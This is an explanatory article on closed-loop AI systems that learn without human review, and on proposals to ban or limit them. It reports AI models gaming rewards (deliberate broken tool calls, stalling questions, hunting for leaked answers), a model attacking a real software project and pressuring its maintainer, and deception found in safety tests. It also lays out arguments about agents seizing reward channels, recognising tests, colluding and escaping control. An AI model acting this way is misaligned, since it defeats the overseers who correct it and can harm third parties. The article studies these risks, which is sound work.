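# Closed-loop AI systems: acting and learning without human oversight, and the dispute over building them

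## What a closed-loop AI system is and how it differs from a supervised one

A closed-loop AI system uses the results of its own actions to change how it behaves, with no person deciding on the change. An open-loop system cannot change its behaviour in response to its results, so someone else must improve it. The usual way of making AI products is closer to open-loop. A company trains a model, tests it and releases it, and when the model has faults, staff decide what to fix in the next one. Much recent research removes people from parts of this process. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. In its main sample, the number of papers rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

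Researchers disagree about whether anyone should build closed-loop systems. Some would wait until they understand alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend. Others would close the loop in stages, with safeguards. A third group thinks the loop is the wrong thing to fear. Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Researchers use "loop" for quite different processes, and "supervised" has two unrelated meanings.

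### Open and closed loops

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a machine or process in a desired state. A central-heating boiler on a timer is an open-loop system. It runs for its set hour however warm the house is, because the timer doesn't measure the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature, comparing it with the temperature someone has chosen, and turning the heater on or off, which changes the next reading. The timer is simpler and works well enough under normal conditions, but it can't compensate for the heat lost through an open window.

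Gordon Seidoh Worley's LessWrong post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (2024) applies the distinction to AI, using the example of a machine that makes paperclips. The open-loop version executes its plan, and if it makes fewer paperclips than it could, it continues to do so until somebody improves it. The closed-loop version observes the shortfall and changes its own behaviour, provided its designers gave it circuits for responding usefully to feedback. Worley emphasises that an open-loop machine needs a person to improve it, and that this person can apply judgement about what they care about each time. He therefore distinguishes the two by whether an AI can modify its behaviour without going through a training process that includes a human, and he proposes this test as the basis for a moratorium.

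The closed-loop paperclip machine changes its own rule for acting, which an ordinary thermostat does not do. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but its rule (say, "switch on below 20 degrees") stays the same. A more elaborate thermostat could record how far the room overshot each evening and adjust its rule accordingly. A control engineer would call both devices closed-loop, but only the second resembles the machine Worley has in mind.

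In a comment on the post, Jordan Reynolds proposed an amended definition, in which a closed-loop system has inputs, a function that turns them into outputs, the outputs, and an evaluation of how well those outputs served some objective. The system must feed the evaluation back into its input, and feeding back the output alone is not enough. A thermostat meets this definition because it acts on the difference between the measured and chosen temperatures, rather than on a record that the heater was running. Reynolds's own example is model predictive control, in which a controller predicts the likely consequences of several possible actions and takes the one that scores best against its objective.

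The amendment changes whether an ordinary chatbot counts as closed-loop. A large language model writes text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything already in the conversation, including the model's own earlier output. Worley's post first defines a closed loop as requiring only that outputs return as inputs, which would make every chatbot closed-loop. Reynolds considers such a chatbot merely autoregressive, meaning that it continues a sequence from the earlier items. It is not closed-loop in his sense because nothing has scored the output before it returns as input. The amendment seems right, since a term that covered every language model would not distinguish one kind from another.

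However, a small addition can make a chatbot a closed-loop system. If a program runs the code in the chatbot's answer and pastes the error message into the conversation, the chatbot receives an evaluation of its output and the loop is closed. The loop is also closed if a second prompt asks the model to grade its own draft and rewrite it, though the grade may be worth little and the rewrite may be no better. Chen and colleagues recount an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that naive attempts can make the answers worse.

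When asked in the comments about language models with no memory between calls, Worley agreed that they are open-loop "in a sense". He said that control theory classes a system as either open-loop or closed-loop, but that some systems are more closed than others because they get more information back and use it more extensively.

### Two meanings of "supervised"

In machine learning, supervised learning means training on examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". The term refers only to where the training signal comes from, not to what happens once the system is running.

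In the other sense, a supervised system is one that people watch and can stop or correct. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on American policy for autonomous weapons uses the word this way when it describes a "human-supervised" weapon as one whose operators can monitor and halt its attacks. A system can easily be supervised in one sense but not the other. A spam filter that learned from labelled mail may delete messages for years without anyone checking, while a robot that learned to walk by trial and error, without labels, may have an engineer beside it ready to stop it. The contrast between closed-loop and supervised AI concerns the second sense, oversight by people.

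### Three loops

Chen and colleagues define an agent as a system built on a language model that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and repeats this until it reaches a stopping condition. They use "harness" to mean everything around the model that makes this possible (the instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules). An agent can take part in three nested loops.

| Loop | Measurement | What changes | Where a person can stand |
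|---|---|---|---|
| Acting within a task | The result of the last step, such as an error message or a camera image | The next action, and the working notes for this task | Before single actions, or between the finished work and its use |
| Learning from experience | A score for whole attempts | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its lasting memory, its tools or its instructions | Before each update takes effect, or afterwards as an auditor |
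| Building a successor | The performance of a new model | The model itself, and perhaps the method of making models | At the choice of research goals, the start of training, or release |

Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, draws the line between acting and learning at the end of an episode, which is one attempt at one task. During the episode the weights, long-term memory, tools and interface stay fixed, and only a short-term buffer changes. Across episodes the agent goes through a cycle: something selects goals, the agent attempts them, something scores the attempts, and something writes an update. With the subscripts for settings left out, the update is

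Aₖ₊₁ = f(Aₖ, Hₖ, Dₖ, V(Dₖ))

where Aₖ is the agent at cycle k, Dₖ the batch of attempts it has just made, V(Dₖ) the scores for those attempts, Hₖ the history of earlier cycles, and f the procedure that writes the change. The output is the agent that enters the next cycle.

Jiang calls such a process an autonomous learning loop if it meets four conditions. The experience must come from the current agent, not from a fixed set of old data. The update must outlast the episode, so improvisation within one conversation does not count, but a line saved to disk does if it changes what the agent does next time. The cycle must repeat. Finally, the goals, the scores and the update must use no annotation, verdict or approval that a person adds while the loop runs. People may prepare answer keys, tests and task lists beforehand, so a loop can be fully autonomous even if humans set every standard in it.

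Jiang uses "self-evolving" only for loops in which the agent also supplies at least part of the goals, the scores or the updates. Other surveys apply the term more broadly, to any AI agent that rewrites its own weights, memory, tools or working procedure based on experience.

When AI companies write of "closing the loop", they usually mean the outermost loop, in which AI systems design and train their successors, which then do the same. This is also called recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the phrase for agents that could build and train models themselves, so that Claude would continuously improve future versions of Claude. The company reports that it has not reached that point and that people still choose the goals.

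*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, describes recursive self-improvement as a process that may be spread over many AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computers, rather than a single program editing its own code. The process is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of work on robots, sets a stricter test, under which a loop is recursive only if it also changes the improvement process itself. Few of the systems it covers pass. By that test, a robot that gets better at folding shirts has improved itself, but the improvement would be recursive only if practice also made the robot better at working out what to practise.

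### In, on and out of the loop

Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, improvements are scored automatically, for instance by a test suite, while people audit the outcomes and control what the company deploys. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe systems with a human on the loop. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service agent, is typical. The system automatically reviews its work, traces the sources of its errors and retrains its model, but each new version must pass evaluation and deployment gates before it serves customers.

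The weapons literature uses the same three phrases differently, to describe who selects and engages a target. The Congressional Research Service takes its definitions from a Department of Defense directive. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators can watch the weapon's attacks and halt them. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention. These definitions concern action. A separate rule in the same directive covers learning, and requires a system to go back through testing and evaluation if machine learning changes how it operates. A weapon could therefore select its own targets and still need retesting before it could act on what it had learned in battle.

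The two documents also use "on the loop" differently. In the AI survey, the person on the loop controls deployment, while in the weapons directive that person can only interrupt. A human checkpoint, where the process stops until a person approves, fails safe if that person is absent, because the process stays stopped. By contrast, a power to halt works only if somebody notices the trouble in time.

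Even with these terms defined, two labels can fit the same system, depending on which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft. The pilot finds a radar track, determines that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates how to hit it. A human is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance to the target. The same ambiguity arises whenever an AI developer promises a human in the loop without saying which of the three loops they mean.

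### One coding agent under three arrangements

One example is an agent that repairs software. In the first arrangement, its weights are fixed and an engineer reads each finished change and accepts or rejects it. The agent reads a bug report, edits some files, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again until the tests pass. A test result is an evaluation in Reynolds's sense, so this innermost loop is closed, and nobody approves the individual attempts. But the agent is open-loop as a learner, because it begins the next day with the same weights and an empty conversation and is as likely as before to repeat an elementary mistake.

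The second arrangement adds a memory. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes one that is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine. The agent writes notes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, for example that certain tests need a local database running. Each new conversation loads the start of an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The agent decides what to save, a message appears when it does, and the user can open, edit or delete the files at any time. The notes change how the agent behaves in later conversations, though it isn't bound to follow them, and the model's weights stay the same.

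Whether a person decided on that difference depends on how the note was made. If the user typed "remember this", the user decided. If the agent inferred a preference from a complaint and stored it, the agent made the change based on evidence from the user, who was on the loop as a possible auditor. Under Jiang's stricter criterion, a loop that runs on a user's corrections is not autonomous at all, because it depends on human verdicts.

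The third arrangement uses the agent's scored work to update its weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer, using reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by reward. Cursor releases a version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, from their interactions with it. It turns the users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the weights. Cursor then evaluates the new version and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

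Users' reactions steer the model, but users neither see nor approve its updates. Whether those updates are closed-loop therefore depends on the step before deployment. Jackson and colleagues do not specify whether a person reads the evaluation results every five hours or a program compares them with a threshold. Each update is closed-loop if a program does the check, whereas if a person does it, Composer has a human on the loop, like the customer-service agent. The learning algorithm is the same in both cases. Composer would enter the outermost loop only if it also took over the Cursor researchers' work of designing the rewards and training for its successor.

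### Alignment, proxy measures and reward hacking

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. It is distinct from ability, since a coding agent may be able to write a correct fix and still submit one that only looks correct. Developers of an open-loop system can examine the model before release and know that users will get the same weights. A closed-loop system keeps changing after it is examined, so its developers need some reason to believe that the good behavior they observed will survive updates none of them has seen.

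A proxy measure is a score that a system is built to raise and that imperfectly represents what people want. Jiang writes R for the ideal reward and V for the feedback the loop actually optimizes. Composer's developers want useful code, and one thing they can measure is whether an edit is still there later. For a later version, Cursor also used a more mechanical proxy. An agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests, the model under training has to rebuild the feature, and the tests supply the reward. Tests are a fairly good proxy, but code can pass them and still be wrong in a case nobody tested. Chen and colleagues rank such signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's opinion of its own work. They observe that the self-improvement demonstrated so far follows the same order.

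*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. In one task from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), the agent receives a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so every correct solution fails it. The instructions forbid tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and tell the agent to abort and explain if it cannot complete the task as specified. An honest agent solves the problem and fails the faulty test, or reports it, while a cheating agent gets a better score by writing code that returns the wrong answer the test expects.

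Agents also cheat on tasks that can be solved honestly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for the answers by searching the project's history for the official fix, inspecting the version-control system's stored data, or searching the disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. These attempts clustered on the hardest problems. Gui interprets the behavior as a shortcut that the models learned in earlier training environments where answers did leak, rather than as a sign of intelligence. If so, the learning loop produced the habit by rewarding it.

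Composer developed two such habits in live use. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, and so never received a bad mark. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if no one had intervened. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. But more training on the old reward could not have fixed either fault. Cursor's staff, working outside the loop, fixed the first by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward after monitoring revealed the trend.

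## The case for not building them until alignment is understood

Cursor's staff could correct Composer's two bad habits because they noticed them and still controlled the reward. People who oppose building closed-loop systems worry about a more capable system, one that leaves its developers no time or no means to step in. Their case has several versions, most of which rely on some or all of five premises:

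1. A closed-loop system changes its behaviour so as to raise a proxy measure.
2. The proxy measure does not fully match what people want.
3. Human correction brings in judgement that the proxy measure leaves out.
4. A capable enough system may become impossible to correct before anyone sees that something has gone wrong.
5. Nobody can yet verify, before a system runs, that it is aligned.

From these premises they conclude that nobody should build capable closed-loop systems until the fifth is no longer true.

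### Which premises carry the weight

The first premise is close to a definition, since a system can't learn from its results without some way of scoring them. Composer illustrates the second, because its broken tool calls and needless questions protected its score while making the model less useful. But these two premises don't justify a ban. A company that pays its sales staff by commission also relies on an imperfect measure, and when the staff find ways to abuse the scheme, the company changes it.

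The third premise needs some care, because a failed test or a crashed program also corrects a coding agent, and a manager who approves every update without reading it contributes no judgement. People can add knowledge of what the score was for. Composer's clarifying questions triggered no error, and it took someone who knew why Cursor wanted a coding agent to see that Composer was editing too little. If automatic checks could catch faults like that, removing people from the loop would do little harm and the argument would fail at this premise.

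The argument depends most on the fourth premise, that a fault developers could otherwise repair may become one they can't. If it is false, developers can treat closed-loop AI like most other technology, releasing it, watching it and fixing what breaks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* supports the premise, arguing that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would act in advance to make sure it achieves that objective, including by acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, likewise connect imperfect objectives with the danger of systems that people may be unable to control. The premise is only that this *may* happen, however, so the case for a ban depends on how likely it is. Two people could accept all five premises and still want different laws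 if one put the chance at one in ten and the other at one in a million.

The fifth premise, that developers can't yet verify alignment, is the reason for waiting until it is understood. If they could verify it, they could do so first and close the loop afterwards. Aguirre (2025), a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that they can't. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* he compares a trained model to an intelligent psychopath, who knows what other people consider right and can act accordingly when doing so is useful, but doesn't care. He argues that training can change a model's output, but that nobody has even a theoretical method for making the model reliably value what people value.

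Verification of a closed-loop system must also cover its updates. Composer's five-hour cycle would produce about 1,750 updates in a year of continuous running. Suppose each update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious fault that the automatic checks miss. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one such fault in a year would be about 83% (1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰). The fault rate is invented, and a later update might repair an earlier fault, but the calculation shows how a low risk per update can add up to a high risk over a year. Experiments on safety decay, the gradual loss of safe behaviour as a system learns, give some evidence of how large the real risk is.

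The argument also depends on a premise that its supporters often leave unstated, that a ban would do less harm than it prevents. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without the most powerful systems, and he counts that as a real loss. But he argues that people who wait can still have the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. That reasoning works better for humanity as a whole than for a patient who will die during the delay. It also assumes that developers would comply with the ban, though competition gives them reasons not to.

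### Worley's moratorium

Worley builds his case on the third premise and supports it by comparing two ways of controlling nuclear weapons. He considers a "dead hand" device, which launches a retaliatory strike automatically, potentially much more dangerous than a system in which a person makes the final decision to launch.

The comparison covers only part of his case, because a dead hand follows a fixed rule and learns nothing. Its danger comes from acting without a human checkpoint, and its action also cannot be undone. A developer can reverse most software updates by restoring the previous weights, so the comparison applies to them only if the fourth premise is true and the system can prevent the restoration or do lasting damage first.

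Worley's proposed moratorium would cover any autonomous system that runs without a person in the loop, though his main targets are AIs that improve themselves or train others. "If I had to put a number on it," he writes, such a moratorium would perhaps make us 20% safer. He doesn't say what the 20% is a percentage of. If he means cutting the existing risk by a fifth, a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%. If he means twenty percentage points, the risk must be at least 20% to begin with. The figure is best taken as a sign that Worley expects the moratorium to help somewhat but leave most of the danger in place.

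He acknowledges several reasons it might fail. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them, and a system can be open-loop at one level and closed at another, like a language model with fixed weights and a changing memory. A closed-loop system could pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control it. Even a system that only people improve could become dangerous, because those people close a loop around it.

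Readers of the post raised two further objections. One called the proposal a non-starter because it achieves safety by crippling what AI can do. Worley replied that most AI safety policies work that way, and that he was describing something a government might impose, not claiming to have solved the problem. Reynolds pointed out that closed-loop AI already runs much of industry. Process plants have used controllers containing neural networks since the mid-1990s, and engineers limit how far and how fast those controllers can change each setting. A moratorium on every autonomous system without a human in the loop would also cover these controllers. Worley's narrower target, AIs that improve themselves or train others, mostly avoids this problem, though some industrial controllers also adapt as they run.

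### Agents that nobody can safely test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 *Science* article by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that regulators forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period.

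Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the reasoning in an interview with the Center for AI Policy recorded in September 2024. The reasoning draws on a paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne about agents trained by reward, and it rests on four assumptions. The first is that the agent forms and tests hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does. The second is that it gathers information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The third is that it doesn't rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the physical process that delivers the reward. The fourth is that the drawbacks of experimenting with that process aren't extremely large.

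Suppose an agent runs a warehouse, and a manager types a score into a computer each evening. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: reward depends on how many parcels arrive on time, or it depends on the number in the computer. On most days both predict the same reward. The agent can test them by changing the number itself, and if the experiment has little downside, a rational agent will try it. Once it finds that reward depends on the number, delivering parcels is at best an indirect way to get reward.

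Cohen then adds the condition that the agent has some course of action it can expect to end in a successful takeover of human infrastructure. The one remaining problem for an agent that already controls its own reward is that somebody might take that control away. Spending more energy on defence makes this less likely but never impossible, so the agent always has a use for more resources. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent would probably escape human control and, as a side effect, cause human extinction. In a shorter version, which he admits is not quite careful enough, Cohen argues that very advanced agents of this type will be good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising it requires eliminating threats to it.

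If the assumptions hold, this is a good reason to accept the fourth premise. But they describe an idealised agent, and Cohen makes no claim about which agents companies are likely to build. He says that today's chatbots are technically reinforcement learners but not very strong ones, because most of their ability comes from imitating human text. That could change if more of their ability comes from training by reward, which companies now use heavily for coding agents.

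The planning horizon matters as much as the reward. Cohen has designed an agent called Boxed Myopic AI, which works with a person in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it gets during the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect that reward. It could learn across many episodes and still have no incentive to take over anything beyond the room. An agent with frozen weights, by contrast, could pursue a goal for many years without learning from experience. Cohen's argument therefore supports a ban on agents that pursue reward over long periods, and it applies to closed-loop systems only when they do so.

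The article's case for acting early depends on the difficulty of testing whether an agent would escape human control if it could. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes the problem as finding this out without giving the agent a chance to escape. A developer might try a simulation that the agent mistakes for the real world. Cohen expects this to work only on weaker agents, since an agent that recognises a test has every reason to pass it. He says researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the method works on the best agents of the day, and none would apply to an agent that can recognise the simulation.

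Cohen has a similar objection to using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. If all of them seek reward, the strongest could take control of the rewards and set every system's to the maximum, including its supervisors'. This collusion would need little coordination, because the others would only have to do nothing. He thinks the method would work with systems that purely imitate people, and he would exempt those from the ban. He acknowledges that someone might retrain an imitator towards another objective and bring out abilities that its imitation had hidden.

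To enforce the ban, Cohen would write the definition of a long-term planning agent into law and use a proxy for capability, such as the amount of computation used in training. He calls that measure crude and expects it to stop some harmless systems. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that training computation may not reflect the danger at all. Much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from computation it does while answering. An agent can also search for a good sequence of steps and then retrain its model on what it found, which merges training and use. A legal threshold based on the original training run would not count that later learning, which is what makes a system closed-loop.

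Osogami would regulate the number of actions an agent may take without human involvement. In the simplest form of his rule, if experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, then sequences of up to T actions carry low risk, and regulators may allow them. The limit would therefore rise one action at a time. The rule is easier to apply than one that requires a regulator to know the state of the whole world, because an agent's actions are observable. But it assumes that danger increases gradually with the number of actions. Osogami describes an agent that behaves well only until a set date, and regulators could not foresee that change from its harmless record, however long.

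### What two failures in 2026 add

Two episodes in 2026 bear on the fifth premise, though neither involved a system learning without supervision. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

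The episode shows that one of the best-resourced developers could not reliably produce a model that met its own standards. Tests did find the fault before release, and the company acted on the results, which is how people who would close the loop in stages want the process to work. This doesn't refute Cohen's argument, because he expects tests to catch agents that don't recognise they are being tested or have no reason to hide. Although a failed test shows that something is wrong, developers can't tell from a pass whether the model is aligned or has learned to pass.

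*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July test of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute, a government body, ran the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

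When the institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Like Aguirre's psychopath, the model could identify the harm and cause it anyway. Developers therefore can't rely on asking a model what it considers acceptable.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have improved their conduct, or the models may have behaved better because they recognised the test, and the replays alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Cohen predicted this ambiguity, and it is strong evidence that tests of this kind can't yet certify alignment. It is much weaker evidence for the fourth premise, because people discovered what Mythos 5 had done,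 and nothing suggests that it had become impossible to correct.

### Arguments against full autonomy

Other opponents object to autonomy in general. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model only supplies an answer for the program to print. At successive levels above that, it chooses between two paths in the program, picks which tool to run and with what inputs, and decides whether to continue to another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

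Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should avoid systems that write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, because complete freedom to do so could let a system override human control. The limit to code "beyond predefined constraints" matters because ordinary coding agents already write and run code, and banning that outright would forbid much of the software industry's current practice. An agent confined to one folder without network access would be within constraints, while one that can install anything on its owner's computer might not be. The proposal needs a rule for deciding how tight the constraints must be.

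Mitchell and colleagues support the ban with a review of products and research, in which they list the values at stake and judge how autonomy affects each. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. Others, especially risks to safety, grow as users give up control. For example, if an outsider hijacks an agent and instructs it to send out confidential data, the damage depends on what the agent can access without approval. This is a reasonable argument about exposure to harm, but they don't measure how often harm occurs at each level. They also recognise that autonomy brings benefits, and recommend semi-autonomous systems as a better balance of benefits and risks.

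In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) divide AI systems into three levels. A first-level system achieves objectives that people set, a second-level system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a third-level system develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight, so many closed-loop systems fall outside the ban. Composer adapts, but Cursor chooses its purpose, so it would stay at the second level even if no person approved its updates. For weapons, however, Adewumi and colleagues consider adaptation without oversight dangerous enough to include in the ban.

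Their twelve arguments range from human extinction and reward hacking to job losses and users' blind trust in AI. They also cite a count of AI incidents in the news, made by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose sharply from February 2023 to more than 600. The rise began a few months after ChatGPT's launch, so it may reflect wider use and closer press attention as well as greater danger. The count also doesn't separate autonomous systems from other AI.

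Opponents of building closed-loop systems acknowledge that companies' existing safety procedures help, but reply that they don't guarantee safety. The same is true of human oversight. Opponents recommend it but leave developers to design it for each use, so a developer could meet the recommendation by having a person read every decision or, on a generous reading, by having someone glance at a screen.

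Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and argues that the gravest risks appear when one system has all three. He would prohibit systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three. He would still allow, under suitable rules, self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and passive systems that answer questions, which may be general and intelligent but do not act on their own. In a footnote he adds that it would be wise to forbid systems that can autonomously self-improve, which is the closest he comes to a ban on the closed loop itself.

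He would enforce this mainly through hardware, because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Governments would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations and its speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. The first cap was higher than the computation any developer had used to train a system by March 2025. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if no one proved them at fault. They could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or sufficiently controllable.

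Aguirre concedes that the caps would weaken with time. He cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI followed the same trend, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about a hundredth of that in five years, and the cap would have to fall with it. He therefore treats the caps as a way to gain time.

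Aguirre also rejects the idea that each generation of AI could align the next. He imagines a fern whose pleasant fronds lead a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but the company will serve the fern only so far as its managers already care about ferns. The analogy shows how an aim can get lost along a chain, but not that the loss is inevitable. People do pass on some commitments through institutions for generations, and a developer could compare each new model with the original aim as well as with its predecessor.

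### Scientist AI as a substitute

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty. Bengio set up a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

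Leaving out a goal is not enough to keep such a system passive. If a developer rewards a forecaster for accuracy, and its forecasts can influence the events it predicts, it may learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. For instance, a prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail by prompting customers to withdraw their money. Under the proposal, developers would fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the real world, so that the system gains nothing from changing events. They could also restrict it to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody heard the forecast. The designers intend both measures to keep the system open-loop.

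They would use a Scientist AI as a tool for building smarter systems more safely. Bengio, in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, also recommends it as a monitor and guardrail for agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a program would block it if the probability exceeded a limit. This would give companies some of the advantages of agents, but it would also bring back some of the problem. The combined system would act and receive feedback even though the Scientist AI itself doesn't, which is one of the loopholes Worley listed. If the agent learned from which proposals got through, the Scientist AI's estimate would become another proxy measure, and the agent might find harmful actions that the estimate misses.

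Aguirre favours similar passive "oracles", but he doubts that they would be easy to keep passive. A highly capable and general system may need only a small addition to become autonomous, as the coding agents built around chatbots suggest. Such systems would give companies something useful to build during a ban, but somebody would still have to stop the companies from making them autonomous.

### What each proposal forbids and what would lift the ban

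Some recent efforts target the most capable systems, whatever loops they contain. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes how governments might act on a similar aim. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China in this scenario make a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions and spend a cautious decade solving alignment, and superintelligence arrives in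 2040.

Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations have sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity. Those statements may show that the companies knew of the danger, but the plaintiffs must still persuade a court that developing the models is an unlawful business practice.

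| Proposal | What it would stop | What would permit the system or lift the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Worley | Autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train others | Putting a person back in the loop; he sets no end date |
| Cohen and colleagues | Long-term planning agents capable of escaping control | Theory and methods that give confidence an agent is safe |
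| Osogami | Runs of autonomous action longer than experience supports | A record of very low risk on slightly shorter runs |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run code beyond predefined constraints | Keeping some human control |
| Adewumi and colleagues | AI that sets its own objectives without responsible oversight | Adding oversight; they reject any time limit on the ban |
| Aguirre | Superintelligence and full AGI, and preferably autonomous self-improvement | Strong guarantees of control, and a decision that includes humanity as a whole |
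| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement and strong public support |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Runaway intelligence explosions | Progress on alignment over about a decade |
| The California lawsuit | Further development of the most advanced models by the companies sued | A ruling for the companies, or whatever terms a court sets |

These proposals would treat the same system differently. Worley's moratorium would cover Composer if a program alone decided when to deploy its updates, but the Statement on Superintelligence would not. A company that built a superintelligence with a person approving every training run would violate the Statement while complying with the letter of the moratorium. A government that wanted to prevent both systems would need to regulate capability as well as closed-loop operation.

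The conditions for lifting a ban are mostly vague. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or who would count them. Aguirre is more exact and asks for the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that number, as regulators already do in other industries where failures kill people. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. He says engineers can produce such proofs for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI will extend them to AI systems. Until it does, a ban that waited for proof could last a very long time.

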